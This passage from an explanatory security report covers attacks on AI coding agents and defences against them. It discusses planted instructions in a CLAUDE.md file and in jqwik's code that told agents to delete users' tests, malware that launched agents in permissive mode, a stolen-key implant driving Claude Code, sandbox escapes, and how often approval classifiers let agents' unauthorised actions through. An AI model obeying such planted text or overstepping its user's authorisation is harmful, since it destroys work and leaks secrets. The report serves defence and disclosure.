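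The bot tried to manipulate a project's AI in only one of the attacks. It replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, which Claude would load as instructions when reviewing the pull request. Claude recognised the new text as an injection and refused to follow it. The attacks that worked did not depend on the victim using an AI model. They used shell injection and workflows that ran a stranger's code with access to the project's secrets.

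The worst-hit target was Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. The attacker stole a powerful token, deleted releases and took the project's page offline for a time. Two tampered versions of Trivy's editor extension then appeared on Open VSX, an open-source marketplace for VS Code extensions. They went further than the Nx attack by trying to launch five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Amazon's Kiro CLI) when a developer opened a project. Each agent was to run in its most permissive mode, with a long prompt that asked it to inspect the system and report what it found. It is unclear whether the attacker got anything useful back.

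Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes how much further a careful attacker could go. In a simulated company network, researchers at the security company Darktrace started with a developer's machine they had already compromised and the Claude credentials stored on it. They set Claude Code to start repeatedly with its confirmation prompts off. Each new process read a job from a shared text file in the victim's Claude account, did it and wrote the result to another file, which the operator read before writing the next job.

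In nine such jobs, the agent found a password on an open file server, generated 190 likely usernames from a list of employees, found the account the password worked for and copied out a 1 GB file. All of the operator's traffic went through Anthropic's servers, so on a network monitor it would have looked like a coding agent at work. Darktrace has not seen criminals do this, and Anthropic has no flaw in Claude to fix, because the attacker starts with the victim's keys. But the attack uses an agent in the same way as the Nx attack, except that here an operator can give new orders.

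### jqwik

The maintainer of jqwik included an instruction in the software telling coding agents to delete their users' tests. This required no stolen token or compromised machine, because the maintainer was authorized to publish releases. A person running their tests would have noticed little.

The AI was the entry point for this attack, which worked only if a model followed the planted text. It was a protest rather than a theft, and it's unclear whether anyone permanently lost work. Developers can easily restore deleted tests if they have committed them to git.

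### The tampered Claude Code extension

In the most serious recent incident, on 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace delivered a backdoored version of Anthropic's extension for using Claude Code inside VS Code and similar editors. The incident involved no manipulation of a model. Cursor, which SpaceX now owns according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, said it lasted from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, just over eleven hours.

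Cursor published its account of the break-in on 13 November. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) and Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* set out the chain:

1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company it paid to train and run models. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it.
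2. The key could only read one storage area, which the two companies used to exchange data. The attacker copied the contents, which included records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.
3. Some of those records contained passwords and keys that nobody had removed. They let the attacker into several of the online services Cursor uses internally, where there were archived code, support conversations and more credentials.
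4. One of the stolen credentials gave access to the cache, the store of ready-made copies from which Cursor's marketplace serves extensions. The attacker put tampered copies of the Claude Code extension there.

Fireworks had two breaches in October, and the key probably leaked in the second. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, dates that breach to 24 October, five days before the extension appeared. The same breach also led to data thefts at Uber and the note-taking company Notion.

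The third step is the one specific to AI. An agent's record of its work contains everything it read and its user typed, so it tends to collect secrets. The attack succeeded even though, according to Cursor, less than 0.05% of its users had session records exposed and less than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials in those records.

#### What the code did

The tampered extension was the genuine one with 66 lines added at the start of its main file, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026). The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had typed anything to Claude. It was meant to let the attacker log in to the machine later over SSH, the standard system for controlling a computer remotely.

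The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in and tried to switch on the machine's SSH service. It then opened a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back. An outgoing connection helps the attacker because firewalls usually block incoming connections from strangers. The code retried the connection about every 60 seconds and set itself to restart after a reboot.

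The code also sent the server the machine's name, operating system and public IP address, the user's git name and email address, and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords. Hall (2026), who runs Phorion, the Mac security company that analysed the extension, calls this reconnaissance in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*. The variable names would show an attacker which of several thousand machines were worth logging in to.

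#### Why it often failed

The login worked only if the SSH service was running, and it is off on most laptops. Turning it on requires administrator rights, which an editor extension normally lacks. The attacker had also made mistakes.

On a Mac, the code checked whether remote login was off. An ordinary user isn't allowed to run that check, so the system returned an error message. The code looked for the word "Off" in the reply, didn't find it and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on. Hall found that on Windows the code passed its setup command to a shell that a standard Windows machine doesn't have.

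Cursor reasonably concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to most Macs and Windows machines, but this does not cover people whose SSH service was already on, which is more common among developers. Cursor also had the attacker's server taken down, which cut the connection and stopped the reports. Uninstalling the extension was not enough, because it left the startup scripts and the attacker's key in place.

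The figure of 5,000 is the largest number of users who could have received a tampered copy, based on requests for particular cached versions. Nobody has confirmed that many infections, and there is no public count of how many machines the attacker entered, if any.

#### Was Open VSX compromised?

The first reports disagreed about where the bad version had come from. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reported on 30 October that Phorion had found the tampered version on Open VSX, which editors such as Cursor rely on because Microsoft restricts its own extension store to Microsoft products. OpenSourceMalware wrote that someone had published it there and wondered whether an Anthropic publishing account had been taken over, but said in the same post that it had not established where its copy came from. Within hours, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security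 disputed the claim.

Cursor's later account supports Sharma. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker placed the files "directly on the cache" and compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's real extension. Hall's advisory also names the Cursor marketplace, and Microsoft said the malicious packages never appeared in its own store or on npm. The confusion is understandable. The copies in Cursor's cache had the genuine extension's identifier and most of its code, and Cursor normally gets its extensions from Open VSX, so an analyst who had only the files could hardly tell whether Open VSX or the cache had delivered them.

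Cursor first named only version 2.1.313 and later added 2.1.312 for Windows and macOS, so anyone who checked their machine only on the first day may have missed 2.1.312.

The attacker could have tampered with any extension in the cache, and presumably chose Claude Code because many developers have it and it is expected to run commands. In a similar attack in the summer of 2025, a Cursor user installed a fake extension for the Solidity programming language from Open VSX and lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake ranked fourth in the search results and the real one eighth. A careful user could have spotted that fake by checking the publisher, but in the October 2026 attack the publisher's name was correct.

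### How interested are criminals in prompt injection?

So far, attackers have shown much more interest in AI accounts. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), by Read and McCarthy of Wiz, lists nine companies, including Fireworks and OpenCode, that disclosed break-ins in October 2026 alone. The attackers went after stored keys, particularly those that give paid access to AI models. In one case, someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes of the theft and later used it for about 800,000 model calls in 30 hours. Three of the companies reported signs that a swarm of AI agents had attacked them. The report describes no prompt injection in any of these break-ins.

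Attackers probably favor stolen keys over prompt injection in large part because a stolen key works every time and is easy to sell, while an injection may fail on one model and work on another. The Nx attackers and whoever tampered with Trivy's extension already had code on the machine, so they could start an agent with their own prompt and didn't need an injection.

Still, there is evidence that attackers are becoming more interested in injections. The Cline attacker succeeded with one, and hackerbot-claw at least tried one. OX Security's survey found injections among the skills it flagged, though it's hard to know how many were written by criminals and how many were researchers' tests. The companies that plant product recommendations in assistants' memories evidently find it worthwhile, and thieves have very likely noticed.

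Known cases are a poor guide to how often these attacks happen, because almost all the known ones were conspicuous. The Nx attackers put the stolen data in public projects, hackerbot-claw worked through public pull requests, and jqwik's instruction was in published code. A quiet injection would leave much less evidence. If a hidden sentence in a web page led an agent to send one key to a stranger, the developer would see that the agent had finished its task. They might learn of the theft months later from a cloud bill and have no reason to connect it to the agent.

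"No known exploitation" therefore means different things for different products. Microsoft runs Microsoft 365 Copilot on its own servers, so it can at least search its records for signs of an attack like EchoLeak. A coding agent runs on the developer's machine, and the vendor may keep no record of what the agent read or which commands it ran. Investigators of the tampered extension had the code, the relevant hours and the attacker's address, but users still had to check the SSH logs on their own computers to find out whether anyone had logged in.

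## How are the flaws found, reported and patched?

Because quiet attacks leave few traces, most public knowledge of these flaws comes from researchers who went looking for them. Many work for companies that sell protection for AI agents, and a named flaw in Claude Code or Copilot is good advertising. This gives them a reason to look hard, but also to make each finding sound as bad as possible.

### Tracing text to a dangerous call

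Researchers traditionally find flaws by reading the program's code. They pick a point where an outsider's text enters the program (the source) and an operation that is dangerous with the wrong input, such as starting another program (the sink). They then follow the text from the source to the sink and look for a missing check.

Obsidian Security did this for programs that connect to MCP servers, including Windsurf and Gemini CLI. The source was the login address that a remote server supplies, and the sink was the system command that many of these programs use to open that address in a browser. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so a programmer working on only one could easily miss the problem.

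Documentation and code comments also help researchers find flaws. Elad Meged found an option in git's manual that got him past Anthropic's 23 checks, and a comment in DeepSeek-Reasonix's code described the gap that GitLab's researchers then exploited.

Researchers can trace input through the harness because it is ordinary code. Nobody can trace a sentence through a language model in the same way, so to attack the model they write a text, try it and reword it until it works or they give up.

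### Trying one flaw on every rival

A flaw in one product is a good hint about where to look in others. After JFrog published the login-address flaw in mcp-remote in July 2025, Veria Labs found similar flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI within three months, and Pillar Security found another in OpenCode in 2026.

Forever Security worked more systematically, testing the same three browser rules in five assistants. AIR likewise tried its attack on commit pinning against four agents.

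This method takes little effort and finds many flaws because rival products solve the same problems in similar ways, often with the same packages. Vendors could also use it, by testing each published attack on a competitor's product against their own. Sometimes several people find the same flaw independently. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* reports that GitHub fixed the false address bar in Copilot before Forever had filed a report, so someone else had probably noticed it.

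### AI that looks for flaws

AISLE sells an AI system that searches code for vulnerabilities. Its researchers ran it on developer tools in autumn 2025, and Fort's *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability* describes a flaw the system found in VS Code. A link in a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a saved change, could hide a command. If the user clicked the link, the editor ran the command without warning. The flaw did not involve the editor's AI features.

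Cursor is built from VS Code, so it had the same flaw. AISLE reported the flaw to Microsoft and Cursor, but in 2026 it turned up again in Google's Antigravity, which also uses VS Code's code. Cursor and Google fixed it as soon as they heard about it. Microsoft took somewhat longer, and that delay may be how the flaw reached Antigravity.

Fort gives no figures for false alarms or for how much checking people had to do, both of which matter in judging the system. AISLE's system also found six flaws of high or critical severity in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. One of them had been there for 19 years.

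For ReLeak, Cato's researchers used AI agents both to write malicious prompts and to test them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. This approach suits prompt injection well because an agent can try far more wordings than a person can, and it is easy to check automatically whether the stolen data reached the researchers' server. Attackers could presumably use agents in the same way.

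Varonis found the CoSnitch flaw by questioning Copilot itself. The researchers first asked how a prompt could run without the user doing anything, and Copilot replied that this was impossible because the user has to confirm. They followed each refusal with another question, asking how Copilot's web addresses work and what happens when a page loads with text already in the box. Copilot gave a technical reason for each refusal, which helped the researchers narrow their search. Eventually, while explaining why automatic sending no longer worked, it mentioned an undocumented setting and the protections meant to disable it. The researchers tried the setting, and the prompt ran.

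Varonis calls this "meta-hacking" and believes it applies to any agent that people can talk to, though it has demonstrated the technique on only one product. Copilot correctly said that the setting existed, but it was wrong that the setting no longer worked. Models also invent details, so somebody has to test an answer like this. It is unclear how Copilot knew about the setting.

AI agents can be attacked while they search for vulnerabilities. In the AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire attack, a user asked agents to check a library for flaws, and the library caused them to run its code.

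### From private report to update

Most researchers tell the vendor about a flaw before making it public. The security company Hacktron, for example, reports each flaw privately and publishes the details in its public list, *Advisories*, once a fix is available. Until then, the list gives little more than the product, the severity and the type of flaw, as with a pending remote code execution (RCE) flaw in a JetBrains product.

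OpenCode's login flaw went through most of the usual stages:

1. At the end of August 2026, Pillar Security reported the flaw privately, with everything the developers needed to reproduce it.
2. About a month later, the developers' company, Anomaly, confirmed that it had received the report. It said that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, meaning the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against.
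3. On 28 September, Anomaly released a fix in version 1.18.33.
4. A vendor would normally now publish an advisory and obtain a CVE. Anomaly did neither.
5. On 19 October, three weeks after the fix, Pillar published its findings.
6. Users who heard about the flaw could update.

Researchers often set a deadline for publishing a flaw, so that a vendor can't keep it secret by never fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the common standard. Forever published its findings 94 days after reporting them to OpenAI, which had not replied.

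| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Elapsed time | How users get the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode login address | End of August 2026 | 28 September 2026 | About 4 weeks | Update |
| Cursor browser | 10 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 3 weeks | Update |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | Microsoft's servers |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks | Microsoft's servers |
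| ReLeak, saved files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks | Microsoft's servers |
| ReLeak, Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | Microsoft's servers |
| Plugin4Shell, Claude Code | June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | About 2 weeks at most | Update |
| Plugin4Shell, Codex | June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 weeks at most | Update |
| Plugin4Shell, GitHub Copilot | June 2026 | No fix by 27 September 2026 | At least 12 weeks | None available |
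| Plugin4Shell, Gemini CLI | June 2026 | Google declined on 4 August 2026 | No fix planned | None available |

Some of these times are ranges because the exact reporting dates aren't public. AIR gives only the month for Plugin4Shell. Simonovich reported the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, but it is unclear which flaw was reported on which date.

The quickest fix in the table was also one of the simplest, since Anthropic only had to make Claude Code check which commit git had delivered. CoSnitch took the longest to fix. According to Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026), Microsoft added its first protections in February, but the full fix arrived six months later. EchoLeak took about four months. Aim Labs found and reported it in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known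 AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and Microsoft fixed it in May. Microsoft fixed the ReLeak code interpreter flaw in less than half that time, but took 12 to 16 weeks to fix the other two ReLeak flaws.

A larger dataset also suggests that companies are slow to fix AI flaws. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) covers a report by Cobalt, based on five years of penetration tests (attacks that companies commission on their own systems) and a survey of 455 security staff. Flaws in AI features were rated high risk far more often than other flaws, and companies fixed them more slowly. But the report covers AI features in all kinds of products, and Cobalt sells penetration tests. The table can't settle the question either, because it includes only published flaws.

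### Fixes on the vendor's servers

Microsoft's Copilot assistants run on Microsoft's servers, so a fix there protects everyone at once. Customers did not have to install anything to get the fixes for EchoLeak and CoSnitch.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't see what changed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an account by researchers who had made an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio leak data. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months, but gave no details of the fix. When the researchers tried their attack again, it failed. Their tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier that recognised the attack text and blocked it before it reached the agent. If that is right, the agent is as easy to mislead as before, and a different text might get through.

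The public record can also lag behind the fix, as it did for two of the three ReLeak flaws.

Fixes for a coding agent usually depend on the user. Anyone still running Claude Code 2.1.178 is exposed to Plugin4Shell, and people who keep using Gemini CLI will remain exposed indefinitely. Marketplaces can't repair the flaw because, as AIR explains, the agent itself selects which commit to load. A fix may also have to pass through several developers before it reaches the user, as the repair to the "open" package did before it reached OpenCode.

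### Reports that vendors decline

Many disputes begin at the second stage above, when the vendor decides whether a report describes a vulnerability. Anthropic and Microsoft rejected Forever's browser reports because the user had already agreed to trust the project folder. Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to files that weren't in the folder when the user trusted it.

The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* (2026) describes such a case, reported by Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs. A developer has trusted a project and used Claude Code in it for some time. A stranger then proposes a change that adds an MCP server to the project's settings. When the developer switches to the stranger's branch to review the change and opens Claude Code, it starts the server, possibly before the developer has typed anything. Anthropic replied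 that this was working as designed, because trusting a folder also covers whatever the user later checks out into it, including other branches.

Anthropic's rule is harder to defend here than in TrustFall, because the developer trusted the project's maintainers, and the stranger isn't one of them. Developers also look at a pull request to decide whether to accept it. Anthropic's strongest point is that running the tests on a stranger's branch also runs the stranger's code, and developers are supposed to know that. Cursor treated a similar problem, MCPoison, as a vulnerability and fixed it.

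A company can also reach different decisions on two reports of the same flaw. Forever reported the Claude Desktop file-reading flaw to Anthropic on 23 July 2026, and Anthropic declined the report. Noma Security reported the same flaw on 24 July, and Anthropic accepted it. Anthropic may have had a good reason, for example if Noma's report demonstrated more harm, but two reviewers may just as easily have judged the reports differently. By 29 October, nobody had confirmed a fix.

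When a vendor calls a shared design intentional, everyone who uses it has to fix it themselves. Anthropic declined to change how MCP starts local servers, so OX Security went to the affected projects one at a time, and the projects it didn't contact had to find out for themselves. OX made more than 30 disclosures, which led to at least ten CVEs of high or critical severity.

### Fixes without an advisory

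Oddly, Anomaly repaired a flaw in OpenCode that it said it had no duty to prevent. Because it had ruled malicious servers out of scope, it could consistently argue that there was no vulnerability to announce. But security scanners and dependency alerts rely on published records. Pillar warned that they would not flag the affected installations, Poireault reports, so a company could have hundreds of them and see no alert.

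The equivalent flaw in mcp-remote did get a CVE, so companies that used the package could at least scan for the vulnerable versions. AuthZed, which makes access-control software, reports that the package had more than 437,000 downloads and that integration guides from Cloudflare and Hugging Face recommended it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also fixed Plugin4Shell without a CVE or an advisory, at least up to the time AIR published, though Codex's change list included a line about verifying plugin commits. The nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 covered matters such as dropped connections and scrolling but did not mention the fix. It is unclear why Anthropic left it out, since it had published CVEs for several earlier Claude Code flaws. Copilot users had even less warning. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI described a pinned plugin as immune to changes in branches, the guarantee that Plugin4Shell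 breaks.

Delaying an advisory can be reasonable, because publishing it shows attackers where to look before everyone has updated. This reason is weaker for open-source programs such as OpenCode and Codex, where anyone can compare the old and new code to see what the developers fixed. AI makes this comparison much easier. In October 2026, AISLE's researchers published a test of how well language models can spot security fixes in public code changes before a CVE exists. Attackers can use models the same way, while users who rely on a scanner get no warning.

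### Bounty rules and the Cyber Resilience Act

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. The rules typically require researchers to test only on their own accounts and machines, leave other people's data alone, report privately and wait for a fix or an agreed date before publishing. In return, the vendor usually promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The vendor decides which flaws qualify. Anthropic paid Meged for his bypasses, but Friendly Fire fell outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies. A researcher whose report is out of scope has no claim to payment and often no agreed timetable, so publication is the main way to put pressure on the vendor.

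The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes some of these decisions away from vendors. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had to report any vulnerability in it that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the company must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

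None of the flaws in the table seems to have triggered this duty, because nobody has reported attackers using them. But the tampered Claude Code extension that Cursor's marketplace delivered in October probably counted as a severe incident, because the act's definition includes incidents that can put malicious code on users' systems.

The rest of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Companies will then need a policy for handling researchers' reports and, once they have released a security update, will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected products. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to update. A silent fix like the one for OpenCode would then be hard to defend if Anomaly supplies the program commercially. The act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. It covers online services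 only where a product needs them to work, so it may affect Copilot less.

The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the definition makes no exception for behaviour the vendor intended. A regulator could therefore disagree with Anthropic about what a user accepts by trusting a folder.

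## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A patch closes one known flaw, so vendors and users also need defences that limit the damage from unreported flaws and from models that follow instructions they should ignore. Several such defences exist, but those that block more attacks also tend to block more ordinary work.

### Approval prompts

Asking the user before each risky action should stop most attacks if users read the prompts carefully, because the attacker's command appears on the screen before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some dialogs more closely than others.

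Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue.

The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with access to a company's servers. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing approval prompts. Careful developers probably do better than 13.6%, but they are unlikely to do well after the fiftieth prompt of the day.

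Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt is misleading, as in Choi and colleagues' tests, or doesn't mention what will run, as with some trust prompts. Prompts also slow work down. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of them a day, and the agent waits for each answer.

### Lists of allowed commands

Users and vendors can cut the number of permission prompts by listing commands that run without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter, is fairly safe, but many people write much broader ones. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written their own rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. It's unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Permission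 checks are bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

A list of allowed commands also has to match what the shell will do. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in Cursor before version 2.3 (CVE-2026-22708) that let commands built into the shell run even when the list was empty. Elad Meged's "git push" attack exploited a similar mismatch. Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands from its GitHub action, which is more reliable than inspecting the text of each command but limits what the agent can do.

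### Sandboxes

A sandbox doesn't have to judge whether a command is safe. It restricts what any command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code, which relies on features of the operating system (bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS) and covers every program that a command starts:

- Commands can read and write in the current folder but cannot change files outside it.
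- Commands can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against an approved list and asks the user about new ones.

Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the user's login keys to a stranger. Without the file limit, it could change files to get out of the sandbox. Because commands can run freely inside these limits, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. It runs on Windows only through the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

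Anthropic has published its sandbox software as open source, and developers can use it to confine MCP servers, which Codex's sandbox doesn't cover.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that with sandboxing even a successful prompt injection "is fully isolated". At least three later flaws in Claude Code contradict this:

- GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a settings file that the sandbox failed to protect if it didn't exist when Claude Code started. Hostile code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook to it, and the hook ran outside the sandbox at the next start. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.
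- In NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link to a place outside the project. Claude Code's own file-writing, which was not sandboxed, then followed the link. Neither could write there alone. Version 2.1.64 fixed the flaw.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), from July, involves worktrees, which are extra working copies of a git project. Confusion about their names and locations let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox.

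In all three, a restricted program leaves something behind that an unrestricted program later trusts. Cursor's sandbox had the same problem with git hooks. These are ordinary, fixable bugs, and an attacker generally has to hijack the agent before using one, so a sandbox with occasional flaws is still much better than none.

Even a perfect sandbox has to allow some traffic. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the rules permit email, an injected prompt can make the agent send data out in a plausible message. The agent can also add hostile code to the project, which the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation.

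### Automatic approval by a second model

Anthropic designed auto mode for people who would otherwise switch off approval prompts. It works like this:

1. When the agent reads a file, web page or tool result, a separate check looks for planted instructions. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt.
2. The agent requests an action. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no further check. Auto mode suspends user rules that are broad enough to permit any code.
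3. A classifier, itself a language model, makes a quick decision on anything else, such as a shell command. It leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the same material again and makes the final decision.
5. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

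The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain planted text. But with this limited input, the classifier can't always determine where something came from. If a malicious script comes with the project, the classifier may receive only the command that starts it, which is perhaps one reason Friendly Fire got past auto mode.

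Anthropic's engineers published these error rates for the original version, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Error | Quick decision alone | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

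The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

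Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode's classifier, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with invented scenarios. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never had access to, fell from 12% to 7%. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex:

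| Model | No approval checks | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto-review, Codex's version of automatic approval, blocked about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude results provide little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. The attackers had tuned their texts against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the models in the test. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

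Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much worse result. In a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions, many of them because they were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Ambiguous cases are the hardest to judge, so 81% is not an estimate of everyday performance, but the gap in coverage is real. Anthropic exempts these edits from the classifier because users can review them in version control. That doesn't help if an editor immediately acts on a changed settings file, as in IDEsaster.

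The classifier adds little cost. It uses some extra tokens (the units of text that models process), but Anthropic no longer charges most Claude Code users for them. Anthropic calls auto mode a clear improvement for people who bypass permissions and "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

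A hijacked agent can do only what its credentials allow. In the web version of Claude Code, which runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's git login never enters the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for example to make sure the agent is pushing to the right branch, then adds the real login before contacting GitHub. An attacker who takes over the session might add bad code to that branch but can't steal the user's login.

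Red Hat recommends that software publishers use Trusted Publishing, a feature of npm and PyPI. Each release gets a short-lived token that works for one project and one workflow, so there is no permanent key to steal. The Nx and Cline attackers both relied on stolen publishing tokens. Trusted Publishing doesn't stop an attacker who controls the workflow itself, because the workflow can request a new token whenever it runs. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action worked roughly that way. Red Hat therefore also advises giving workflows read-only permissions by default and letting only a protected version tag start a release.

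A credential with narrow permissions can still expose valuable data. The key that Cursor gave Fireworks AI could only read one storage area, but the records there contained other people's passwords. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. When a hijacked agent misuses a valid key, the service receiving the request can't detect the misuse.

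The burden is mostly administrative, since somebody has to set up the proxy or work out the minimum permissions. An agent on a developer's laptop normally has none of this protection because it inherits all the developer's keys.

### Training, filters and attackers who adapt

The defences so far take the model as it is. Others try to make it resist injected text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 such defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each one with a method chosen to suit it. Typically a program proposed an attack text, scored the result, and used the score to write a better one, many times over. These were the results for prompt injection:

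| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filters that look for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | 71% |
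| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Simple attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. One text that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so repeating the user's request made no difference. More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

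The attackers had ample computing power and, against the filters, saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Few real attackers get that much feedback, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user faces. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a published attack success rate near zero is weak evidence that a defence works if nobody has tried to adapt their attacks to it.

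#### PIPETTE and the bigger pile of attacks

Developers often train a model against attacks that an automated attacker has found. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether more successful attacks make better training material, using two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

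The researchers then trained models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, or supervised fine-tuning, which has it copy recorded good behaviour. They attacked each trained model in three new ways on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that Choi and colleagues also used. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks:

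| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
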